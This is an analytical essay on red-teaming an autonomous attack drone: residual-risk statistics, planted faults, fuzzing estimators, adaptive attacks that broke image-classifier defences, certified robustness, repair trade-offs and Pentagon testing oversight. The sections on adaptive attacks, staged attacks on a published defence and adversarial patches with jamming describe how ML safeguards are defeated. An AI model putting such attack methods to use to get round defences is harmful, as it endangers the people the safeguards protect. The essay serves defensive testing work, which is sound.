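Programme managers often want to know whether a serious flaw remains after a red team has found none. The answer depends on how likely a flaw was before the test and how good the team is at finding one. If P is the earlier probability of a serious flaw and d is the chance that the team finds such a flaw when it exists, the probability after an unsuccessful search is

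P(1 − d) / [ P(1 − d) + (1 − P) ]

Suppose a serious flaw was 80 per cent likely before testing, and the team finds such flaws 60 per cent of the time. If the team finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls to 0.32 / 0.52, or about 62 per cent.

The congressional audit of 2018 supports a starting figure as high as 80 per cent, because it reported faults of this kind in nearly all weapons under development. An official who thinks this drone is much better than those weapons might start at 20 per cent, and would then finish at 9 per cent. Reasonable officials can therefore see the same test result and disagree about whether to worry.

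If a second team with the same 60 per cent detection rate also finds nothing, the first official's figure would fall from 62 to 39 per cent, provided the two teams' misses are independent. Teams with the same training and tools will tend to miss the same flaws, so the real reduction could be close to zero.

The officials may never agree on the starting probability that a system has a serious flaw, but they can measure d, the share of serious flaws a red team finds. If the starting probability is 80 per cent and the team finds no serious flaws, the probability falls to 76 per cent for a team that finds only 20 per cent of such flaws, and to 17 per cent for one that finds 95 per cent.

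### Testing the testers with planted faults

Engineers can measure the red team's detection rate by planting faults in a copy of the drone. They might disable the counter that rejects old orders, leave a factory password in the control station and put a backdoor in the detector. The red team doesn't know how many faults there are or where to look.

If the team finds 12 of 20 planted faults, the estimated detection rate is 60 per cent. Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 81 per cent. In the example above, the probability that a serious flaw remains after a search that found none would therefore be anywhere from 43 to 72 per cent, even if everyone accepted the starting figure.

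Planted faults can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose the team finds nine real faults in the same exercise. If those nine are 60 per cent of the total, there were about 15 real faults and about six remain.

Both estimates assume that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. Real faults are probably harder to find, because engineers can plant only faults they have thought of. Engineers can partly solve this by putting back faults they repaired in earlier versions. These faults are realistic, but someone has already found them. A high score on planted faults is therefore weaker evidence than a low one, since a team that misses obvious faults will probably miss subtle ones too.

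Machine-learning researchers have planted weaknesses in models to check whether an attack is strong enough to find them. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test on a published defence for image classifiers. The researchers retrained the model's last layer so that every picture had a slightly altered version that the model would misclassify. A competent attack should have found one every time. The attack used in the defence's original evaluation succeeded in only 60 per cent of these tests, so its failures against the unmodified defence were poor evidence of robustness.

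A weapon programme could run this kind of check before every major evaluation. If the attack software can't defeat a detector built to be breakable, testers should fix the software before judging the real detector.

### Faults that appear only once

The record of a test contains some information about what the test missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method from ecologists, who use the rare species in a survey to estimate how many species the survey missed. If a forest survey finds many species only once, there are probably more to find.

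Suppose the example drone's red team runs 400 trials, and six of them each reveal a fault that appears in no other trial. The estimated chance that another trial will reveal something new is

6 / 400 = 1.5 per cent

We can see why by removing one of the 400 trials at random and treating it as the next one. That trial would reveal a fault missing from the other 399 only if it was one of those six.

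Böhme applied this to fuzzing, in which software generates huge numbers of inputs and runs a program on each. The Department of Defense lists fuzzing among the methods its testers should use. Böhme ran a fuzzer on a widely used image-processing library and recorded the paths the inputs took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to less than one in a million.

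The fuzzer had not crashed the library, so any undiscovered crash had to lie on a path it had not yet taken. The chance that the next input would cause a crash was therefore no higher than the chance that it would take a new path. By contrast, estimates based on the time since the last discovery sometimes changed ten-thousandfold within seconds. Two weeks without a new finding is a similarly poor reason for a manager to stop testing.

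The estimate depends on several assumptions, which suit some tests of the drone better than others:

- **The chance of drawing each kind of behaviour stays roughly constant.** This is reasonable for software that generates random forged orders overnight, but not for people who learn from each attempt.
- **The same input always has the same result.** Bench tests can come close to this. In a flight test, wind, light and the operator's decisions would all have to count as part of the input.
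- **Testers can recognise a fault when it happens.** If nobody records the drone's internal position, a small navigation error may pass unnoticed.
- **The result covers only what the testing tool can generate.** A fuzzer that sends messages to the radio can't test the camera.

The sample must also be fairly large. Böhme cites a proof that the estimator's mean squared error is less than 1/n. For 400 trials, this guarantees only that the typical error is below 5 percentage points, more than three times the estimate of 1.5 per cent. The actual error may be much smaller, but a report should not present 1.5 per cent as exact.

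Learning during a test can also bias its result. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied fuzzers that use what they have found to guide the search. This raises the chance of finding a particular error as the test goes on, and estimators that assume a constant chance substantially understate the remaining risk. An engineer who relied on them might stop when the test needed to run orders of magnitude longer. The same warning applies to human red teams, because they also learn as they test.

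The opposite error can occur when one run reveals many new things at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth run enters an unexplored part of a program and passes through more than 1,000 pieces of code for the first time. Dividing the number of pieces seen once by the number of runs gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Counting the runs that contain at least one such piece gives 3 in 100. In tests on eight real programs, the paper's version of this count had a typical error one-fifth that of the older method.

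A single flight of the drone under jamming might expose eight faults in the lost-link software. The testers should count that flight once. Otherwise, they could take the related faults as evidence that the rest of the drone is full of faults.

These methods therefore suit automated tests that draw from a fixed set of inputs. The estimate is likely to be too low for a human red team, so the programme should not use it as a reason to stop testing.

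### Defences that fell to adaptive attackers

Research on image models shows that defences that passed earlier tests have often failed against new attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year and circumvented seven. These seven made the gradient useless as a guide for attackers, for example by adding randomness, but images that could fool the models still existed, and an attacker who understood the defence could find them another way.

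This was part of a longer pattern. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that researchers had already evaded ten methods for detecting altered images, and that others later broke all 13 defences they examined from 2018 to 2020.

The defence that Zhang and colleagues studied was a more recent attempt. It copies an image at several resolutions, adds noise, and combines the answers from many layers of the model. AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks, left its accuracy at 62 per cent on CIFAR-10, a common test with ten classes of small pictures. Zhang and colleagues then adapted their attack to the defence in stages:

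| Attack on CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Basic gradient attack with more steps | 54.0% |
| Attack designed on a copy without the unusual voting rule | 32.6% |
| The same, averaged over the defence's randomness | 27.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different scoring rule | 11.3% |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best attacks reduced accuracy to 14 per cent, compared with 48 per cent under AutoAttack. These attacks used only known techniques, applied carefully. A weapon programme that tested its detector only with a standard attack package such as AutoAttack would have obtained the higher, more reassuring figures.

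The attackers also made a serious mistake. In their first report, they claimed to have reduced the defence's accuracy almost to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that their software had exceeded the test's limit, which allowed each colour value to change by at most 8 on a scale of 255. Each round started from the picture altered in the previous round, so after 20 rounds the change could reach 160. Fort helped invent the defence and had an interest in defending it, but the attackers agreed with him and corrected their report. The accuracies in the table come from the corrected version.

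Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered pictures and using a separate program to check them against the original model. In a field test, someone outside the red team could measure the panels to confirm that they are within the threat model's limits, then repeat the attack. Without these checks, developers might spend months repairing a weakness that no enemy could exploit.

Fort also found that some of the pictures that fooled the model fooled people too. When he showed a lecture audience an altered picture of a house and a short list of possible answers, most chose "road", as the model had. Fort argues that researchers should reconsider whether such a picture counts as a successful attack, since it may have come to resemble something else. But a disguise that fools both the drone's detector and its operator is more dangerous than one that fools only the detector, so testers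 should count it as a success for the attacker and record separately whether the operator noticed.

Defences against patches have the same weakness. Zheng and colleagues report that attackers who take the defence into account can substantially bypass existing methods. Defences with complex or random components held up relatively well, as did those that look for features common to all patches. The comparison also shows that how well a defence locates patches is the wrong measure of how well it prevents attacks. NutNet was the best at preventing attacks but located patches only moderately well, while NAPGuard was the best at locating them.

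The main exception to this record is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes it as robust in practice but costly for large models. Adversarial training also tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images, and training against one kind of attack does not protect against others.

Anyone who reports that a defence survived an attack should state what the attackers knew about the defence, how long they worked and what they tried after their first attempt failed.

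### Certified robustness

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer. This is stronger evidence than any number of failed attacks, because it also covers attacks nobody has thought of. The best-known method for large image models is randomised smoothing.

The method works on a model that gives one label to each picture. It makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, and runs the model on all of them. The most common label becomes the answer. If an attacker changes the original picture slightly, most of the noisy copies could still have come from the original, so a small change can't overturn a large majority.

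If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the share of copies that receive the winning label, the answer can't change as long as the attacker's alteration δ satisfies

‖δ‖₂ < σ Φ⁻¹(p)

The size ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the noise is 0.5 and agreement is 99 per cent, the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

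A painted panel is much larger than this. Suppose it covers a square of 50 by 50 pixels, each with three colour values, and changes every value by 0.5. There are 7,500 values, so the size of the change is

0.5 × √7,500 ≈ 43

This is about 37 times the guaranteed radius. The guarantee would cover a change of 0.5 to only five colour values, which is fewer than two pixels. More noise would enlarge the radius, but a radius of 43 with the same agreement would require noise with a standard deviation of almost 19. Colour values range only from 0 to 1, so that much noise would make the picture unrecognisable.

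The method also takes a lot of computing. With 1,000 noisy copies per picture, a camera producing 30 frames a second would require 30,000 runs of the model every second. The guarantee also depends on a sample, because nobody can know p exactly. Even if all 1,000 copies receive the same label, the tester can be 99.9 per cent confident only that p is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to about 1.23.

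A certificate shows that the model's answer is stable, but not that it is correct. If the model wrongly classifies a bus as an armoured vehicle with high confidence, smoothing may certify that error.

Other certified defences are designed for patches and work whatever colours the attacker uses. Zheng and colleagues note that these defences require strict assumptions and cover only a preset size and number of patches. For example, a certificate that covers one patch on a vehicle no longer applies if an enemy paints two. For the example drone, a certificate would be useful evidence about the changes it covers, and the red team should focus on the changes it doesn't.

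### Failure rates too low to test

A 1 per cent error rate may be acceptable in a prototype, but it could mean 100 wrong strikes in 10,000 engagements. A government might reasonably demand no more than one in 100,000. Showing that a system meets that limit with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300,000 independent engagements without a wrong strike, or about 41 years of testing at 20 engagements a day.

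Testing can't practically confirm still lower failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers would wait an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, to see one failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years. The paper concerns systems such as aircraft controls, which need far lower failure rates than the example drone, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

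Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that scientific evidence can justify only relatively modest claims. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but includes the caveat that such testing can't easily demonstrate extremely high reliability.

How much combining several systems reduces dangerous mistakes depends on whether they fail independently. If two detectors each make a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 engagements, and the drone fires only when they agree, the calculated rate is one in a million, assuming independence. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which separate programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million test cases, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Two detectors trained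 on similar pictures may share weaknesses too.

These calculations also assume that inputs arrive at random. Suppose a flaw in the drone's software makes it obey any order that contains one particular 32-bit number. A random order has about one chance in 4.3 billion of containing that number. A fuzzer that sends 1,000 orders a second would need about 50 days to try every number, while an enemy who has read the software could send the right one immediately. A very low rate of random failure therefore gives no assurance against an attacker who can find the trigger. To rule out such a flaw, engineers would have to examine the code or prove mathematically that it rejects every unauthorised order.

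### What testing can still do

A test programme can arguably be useful without proving that a system resists attacks in general. Officials often have to choose between two designs, and testing can help them decide even when neither is completely safe.

Suppose testers run the same 100 attacks on detectors A and B. Twenty attacks defeat only A, five defeat only B, and the rest have the same result on both. If the detectors were equally robust to attacks of this kind, a split at least that uneven would occur about four times in 1,000. The testers have good evidence that B is better against these attacks, but they know little about the worst attack on either detector. The comparison is fair only if the attackers tried equally hard to defeat each one.

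Testing is also good at exposing obvious faults. If an attack works one time in ten, 30 independent trials will reveal it 96 per cent of the time. Repairing the most obvious faults can greatly improve a system. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure per input was 98 per cent after programmers had removed one bug and less than 0.1 per cent after they had removed six. Those were accidental errors in ordinary software, and an enemy would look for the ones that remained. But a drone that still has its factory password is vulnerable to almost anyone, and testers can find that fault without estimating the probability of rare events.

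Finally, testing and repair can force an attacker to make more attempts. The basic attack used 500 steps, while the adaptive attack on the image defence used up to 400 steps per picture and averaged up to 100 runs of the model at each step, for a total of up to about 40,000 runs. The difference matters little to a laboratory with a copy of the model, but an enemy who can test a panel only by driving under a drone could never make that many attempts.

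Testers can measure what an attack requires in days of work, equipment and access, as the ARTE score is meant to do. If the red team needed two days to defeat an early version of the drone and six weeks to defeat the latest one, the developers have made real progress against a front-line unit with a few weeks to prepare. An intelligence service with two years to prepare could still defeat the drone.

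## Repairing the faults and deciding whether to field

Suppose the red team fixes patterned panels to the roof of an empty bus and parks it on the range. The example drone passes over it 60 times in autonomous mode, with an inert warhead, while an operator watches and can abort. On 12 passes, the detector labels the bus an armoured vehicle and the drone dives. The operator notices nine of these mistakes and sends an abort order each time. The red team is jamming the link, so none of the orders arrives, and the drone hits the bus on all 12 passes.

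These invented results involve the detector, the radio and the rule that lets the drone continue without its link, so three groups of engineers could each blame the others. The programme should therefore make one person responsible for the finding until a red team has attacked the repair.

### From the finding to a remedy

People outside the red team should first repeat the attack with the same panels, model version and radio software. Ten passes would be too few to dismiss the finding, because an attack that works 20 per cent of the time will fail ten times in a row in about 11 per cent of tests. The testers should also try the panels without jamming. If the nine abort orders then arrive in time, three wrong strikes remain, which would mean that jamming raises the wrong-strike rate from 5 to 20 per cent. A plain tarpaulin is also worth trying, because if it works as well as the pattern,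 training the detector on patterned panels probably won't solve the problem.

Next, the programme has to rate the fault. The Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons to follow Military Standard 882E, a safety standard that ranks hazards by severity and likelihood. Likelihood is hard to estimate because an enemy chooses when to attack, so for red-team findings it makes more sense to record what the attack requires. Unintended engagements and lost missions also need separate ratings, because in a combined score enough successful missions could outweigh a mistaken attack on a bus full of people.

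| Finding | Worst unintended engagement | Mission loss | What the enemy needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels and jamming make the drone hit a bus | Dozens of civilians | One drone | Panels and a jammer |
| The drone obeys a forged attack order | Anyone within its range | Control of the drone | Radio engineers, perhaps a stolen key |
| Panels hide a tank | None directly | One target escapes | Panels |

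A commander might accept that some tanks will escape. The other two faults should block fielding until engineers repair them. The bus fault is more urgent because a front-line unit could mount that attack.

The formula for wrong strikes, U = e × (1 − s × a), helps compare remedies. Here the detector's error rate, e, is 0.20, the share of wrong strikes the operator tries to stop, s, is 0.75, and the share of her stop orders that arrive, a, is zero. The effects in this table are assumed, and a real programme would have to measure them.

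| Remedy | Assumed effect | Wrong strikes under the same attack | What to attack next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the detector on the panels | e falls to 0.15 against new panels | 15% | Other patterns, tarpaulins |
| Add a thermal camera and require both to agree | e falls to 0.10 | 10% | Heaters, insulation, misaligned images |
| Add a second radio channel for abort orders | a rises to 0.80 | 8% | Both channels at once, forged aborts |
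| Forbid autonomous mode near civilian traffic | No new attack there without approval | 0%, if the drone knows where it is | False satellite positions |
| Cancel the drone | No drone | 0% | The weapon that soldiers use instead |

Suppose the first three remedies together cut e to 0.06 and raise a to 0.80. The wrong-strike rate would then be 2.4 per cent, still above a pass mark of 1 per cent. Short of cancellation, only restricting the drone's use would meet the mark. Cancelling makes sense if the restricted drone is no longer useful, but soldiers may then fall back on artillery, which also sometimes hits the wrong target.

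Each remedy can also cause missions to fail. If the ordinary camera detects 90 per cent of tanks, the thermal camera detects 85 per cent, and their misses are independent, a drone that requires both cameras to detect a tank will find only about 77 per cent of them.

A red team should attack a repair as if it were a new part of the weapon. For example, engineers might add a channel for sending abort orders through jamming, and leave out the authentication code to keep the messages very short. This would reduce the danger to civilians, but the enemy could stop every attack by sending false abort orders until engineers authenticated the new channel too.

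The retest also needs enough passes. Twenty passes without an error would be good evidence that the old panels work less well, but the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the error rate would still be 14 per cent, far above the maximum allowed.

### When a repair moves the weakness

If an enemy jams 40 flights in every 100, a drone that returns home when jammed loses 40 missions, and the obvious repair is to let it carry on alone. With one engagement per flight and the error and supervision rates used earlier (5 and 90 per cent), the numbers of wrong strikes per 100 flights are

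returns when jammed: 60 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.3

continues when jammed: 0.3 + 40 × 0.05 = 2.3

The communications engineers can report that they have rescued 40 missions. Nobody has touched the detector, but wrong strikes are now almost eight times as common. To bring them back to 0.3, the detector's error rate would have to satisfy

(60 × 0.10 + 40) × e = 0.3

which gives an e of about 0.65 per cent instead of 5. If the enemy also disguises vehicles and pushes the error rate to 40 per cent, the drone that returns makes 2.4 wrong strikes per 100 flights and the one that continues makes 18.4. Any programme that answers jamming with more autonomy should therefore tighten the detector's pass mark at the same time and repeat the attacks on the model.

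A repair meant to address a fault in the model can also weaken the communications link. To help the operator recognise false labels, engineers might send her a wider and sharper picture. Suppose the old picture took 10 radio packets, the new one takes 40, and jamming blocks 2 per cent of packets at random. Without retransmission, the whole picture arrives 82 per cent of the time with 10 packets (0.98¹⁰) and 45 per cent of the time with 40. Longer transmissions also give the enemy more time to locate the transmitter.

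### How often programmes repair what testers find

The best-known figure on repairs comes from the congressional audit of 2018. Lawfare's *Summary* of the audit recounts that a test team found administrators had corrected only one of 20 cyber vulnerabilities identified by earlier testers. The auditors were using one system to illustrate a problem, so 5 per cent is not an estimate of the usual repair rate. Difficulty doesn't explain every neglected fault, since other teams got in by guessing an administrator's password or using a default one, and both are easy to change.

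Frank Kendall, who ran the Pentagon's weapons buying and testing from 2012 to 2017, disputed some of the audit's pessimism. He told the Center for Public Integrity (2018) that his colleagues had examined cybersecurity aggressively well before 2014, when the auditors said major scrutiny began. An earlier start would not show how many faults the Pentagon repaired.

No newer repair rate for weapons seems to be public. In 2019, DOT&E described a "find-fix-verify" approach, in which its teams explained how they had broken in, helped develop repairs and then checked that the same attack no longer worked. In another older review, DOT&E noted that red teams were finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. It still judged that defences were not improving faster than the abilities of likely enemies, who kept finding ways around the repairs.

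DOT&E's report for 2025 suggests that follow-up remains slow in at least one command system. The Air Operations Center, which commanders use to plan and direct air campaigns, is moving to new software called Block 20. For the fourth annual report in a row, DOT&E recommended that the Air Force test the software's supply chain for cyber weaknesses. It has also asked since 2022 for a way to collect data on the system's reliability. These are missing tests and data rather than known faults left open, but they can leave faults undiscovered and therefore unrepaired.

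A useful repair rate would count only repairs that have survived a new attack, and would be broken down by severity. If each of 20 faults alone would let an intruder take over the control station, repairing 19 gives a rate of 95 per cent, but the intruder can still take over using the remaining fault.

### Access to the weapon

A developer usually holds the detector's weights, the training pictures and the details of the drone's interfaces. The Pentagon's testing manual requires programme managers to give testers the data and technical specifications, but a manager can't hand over what the contract did not buy. For the example drone, the contract should give the government:

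- the weights in a form that testers can run and alter, with the training pictures and their labels
- documents for every interface, and a way to feed recorded pictures to the detector
- full logs from each test flight
- the right to attack every update before installation and to share the results with other government testers
- a deadline and a price for repairs, and the right to hire another company if the developer misses the deadline

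Without the model's weights, the red team could not fully simulate an enemy who has captured a drone. The government might also depend on the developer to retrain it, which would let a company that caused a fault decide when to repair it and how much to charge.

Testers need to be involved when officials plan the purchase, because the developer has little reason to grant these rights afterwards. In December 2025, GAO recommended that Pentagon policy require testers' involvement in acquisition strategies. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

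A formal right to data does not guarantee that testers can get usable data. Testers visited Air Operations Center sites that already had Block 20, but DOT&E reports that operational constraints, administrators' decisions and poor support from the programme office kept them from collecting what they needed. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that a work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted DOT&E's access to its own test data for about two months. A contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, manages the data repository, and GAO has asked whether the Pentagon should build its own.

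### The cuts to the test office

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to DOT&E. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) attributes the order to an internal review, which found that "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" reduced the Pentagon's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

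Published figures for the size of the cut differ partly because they start from different totals. The order cut the office from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader (Military Times, 2025), a reduction of about half. But the office was authorised to employ 126 civilians, so it lost 76 per cent of its authorised civilian posts. Hegseth also ended contractor support within seven days (Military Times, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025.

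The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Therefore, 173 is the number left after the removals, although Breaking Defense reported it as the starting total.

Fast-track programmes are a larger gap. By February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on the "middle tier" pathway, which fields weapons sooner by skipping some of the usual steps. Its staff told the auditors that the military services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. If the example drone took this route, Directive 3000.09 would still require testing, but the service that wanted the drone might be the only one checking the tests.

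GAO acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle. Senator Jack Reed called the cuts "reckless and damaging". The auditors identified a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but they did not identify a confirmed case. As of June 2026, the office was studying its workload at the request of Congress.

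Outsiders would now find such a case harder to spot. In August 2026, the office put its public reports behind a login that requires a Pentagon identity card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said that enemies could use AI to assemble the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that publishing the reports helps ensure serious faults get fixed.

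The official's worry is a reasonable basis for withholding details of how an attack works, but a weaker one for withholding whether testing was adequate or how many systems failed. Congress and voters learn a good deal from that information, while an attacker learns little. The office already kept its most sensitive cyber findings in classified reports.

### Two senior reviews

The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before fielding, unless an exemption or waiver applies. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. DOT&E belongs to the working group that supports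 these officials but has no vote on approval.

Before development, the officials mostly examine the design and the test plans. Before fielding, they must verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and that its safeguards against tampering and cyber attack are in place. They also check operator training, monitoring of later changes and the legal review.

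One requirement is that tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour that appears in service. The programme can use the bus finding to measure this speed by recording how many days pass between the red team's report and when every drone carries a detector that has survived a new attack.

The Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

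- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against sudden or massed attacks, and select only objects as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects

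Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review. The example drone is not exempt, because it has an autonomous mode and attacks vehicles on the ground. If the programme removed that mode in response to the bus finding, the drone would become exempt. The change would make the drone safer as long as engineers deleted the mode. If they only switched it off, an intruder might switch it on again. A commander would need specific approval to switch it back on.

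A repair can also send an approved weapon back to the reviewers, who must reassess it if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those they approved. Retraining the detector on a few hundred new pictures probably wouldn't require another review, but letting the drone keep operating without its link probably would. The directive gives no measure of a substantial difference, so a rushed programme has reason to describe its changes as small.

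In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews at the request of any of the other officials involved. The separate testing rules still apply under a waiver, but senior officials no longer have to verify that testers followed them. The directive sets no expiry date for the waiver and does not require a later review. For the example drone, a sensible waiver would last a few months, cover a fixed number of drones and come with a list of unrepaired faults for the soldiers who fly them.

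### Whether testing can justify fielding

Officials who favour fielding with limits can point to the Pentagon's ethical principles, which call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within those uses. On this view, a programme might field the drone only in supervised mode, away from towns, and with an authenticated abort channel. It would then have to show only that the drone is safe under those conditions, which testers can check, rather than safe everywhere.

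The Air Force did something similar, with less at stake, when it fielded a software release for the Air Operations Center in fiscal year 2025 despite judging it effective with limitations but not suitable for service. It rated the next release both effective and suitable. That history supports early release when engineers can correct a fault a few months later, but it is weak evidence for the early release of a weapon whose first serious mistake could kill people.

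Restrictions on the drone's use also have to hold up under attack. A rule that keeps the drone out of towns fails if the enemy can shift the drone's estimate of its position, and commanders may relax the rule when a battle goes badly. The red team should therefore attack each restriction that the approval depends on, as it does each repair.

Others accept more risk in exchange for speed. In a speech quoted by Military Times, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers who wait for a finished weapon may die without it, the enemy keeps changing its methods in the meantime, and use in the field reveals faults that no test range would.

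This argument is strongest when a fault only makes missions fail and engineers can repair it with software. It is weaker for hardware. The Air Force plans to order 69 per cent of its re-engined B-52 bombers before their initial operational test, and DOT&E has questioned that overlap. If a red team found the bus fault after a factory had built 700 of 1,000 drones, engineers could send a software update to all 700, but if the repair needed a thermal camera, someone would have to fit one to each drone. The argument is weakest when the risk falls on civilians, who gain little from quicker delivery and have no say in it.

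Early fielding can also leave too little evidence to judge a system. In 10 of its 28 system evaluations for 2025, the test office lacked the data for a full assessment because the systems were still in early testing or had gone into service early. Of the 11 systems whose effectiveness it could assess, it rated four effective.

Human Rights Watch, which has campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2012, argues that test results cannot settle whether to field them. It says machines cannot make the judgements that the laws of war require, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. It also argues that nobody could properly be held responsible for unlawful killings, and that leaving life-and-death decisions to a machine violates human dignity.

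Testing can answer part of the question of whether to field the drone. Testers can measure how often it mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle, and a high rate is evidence that it can't tell civilians from lawful targets. But whether destroying one vehicle justifies endangering the people beside it depends on what the commander knows and hopes to gain, so there may be no correct label to test against. The objection that autonomous killing violates human dignity would stand even if the drone made fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

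Attacks make it harder to assign responsibility. If an enemy disguises a bus and jams the abort order, he has helped to cause the deaths. The commander who enabled autonomous mode and the officials who knew about the fault may share the blame. A record of the finding, the rejected remedies and the person who accepted the remaining risk would help investigators decide who is responsible. Critics can reply that even a good record does not mean that a human decided to make the strike.

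### What governments have agreed

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that 128 countries have ratified. In 2019 its members adopted 11 non-binding guiding principles. Under these principles, countries that develop or acquire such weapons should consider safeguards that include cybersecurity against hacking and data spoofing, and risk assessment and measures to reduce risk should be part of design, development, testing and deployment. A red-team programme would fit the principles well, but they set no pass mark and do not require an independent tester.

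The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The members agreed to spend two more years working on a possible instrument.

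Government experts will also recommend what legal form it should take, which could still be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the General Assembly a month earlier.

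The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. Red-team results would matter a great deal under the first ban, because if a few panels can make a drone attack a bus, the drone is hard to call predictable. The ban on weapons designed to target people would apply regardless of how well they performed in testing.
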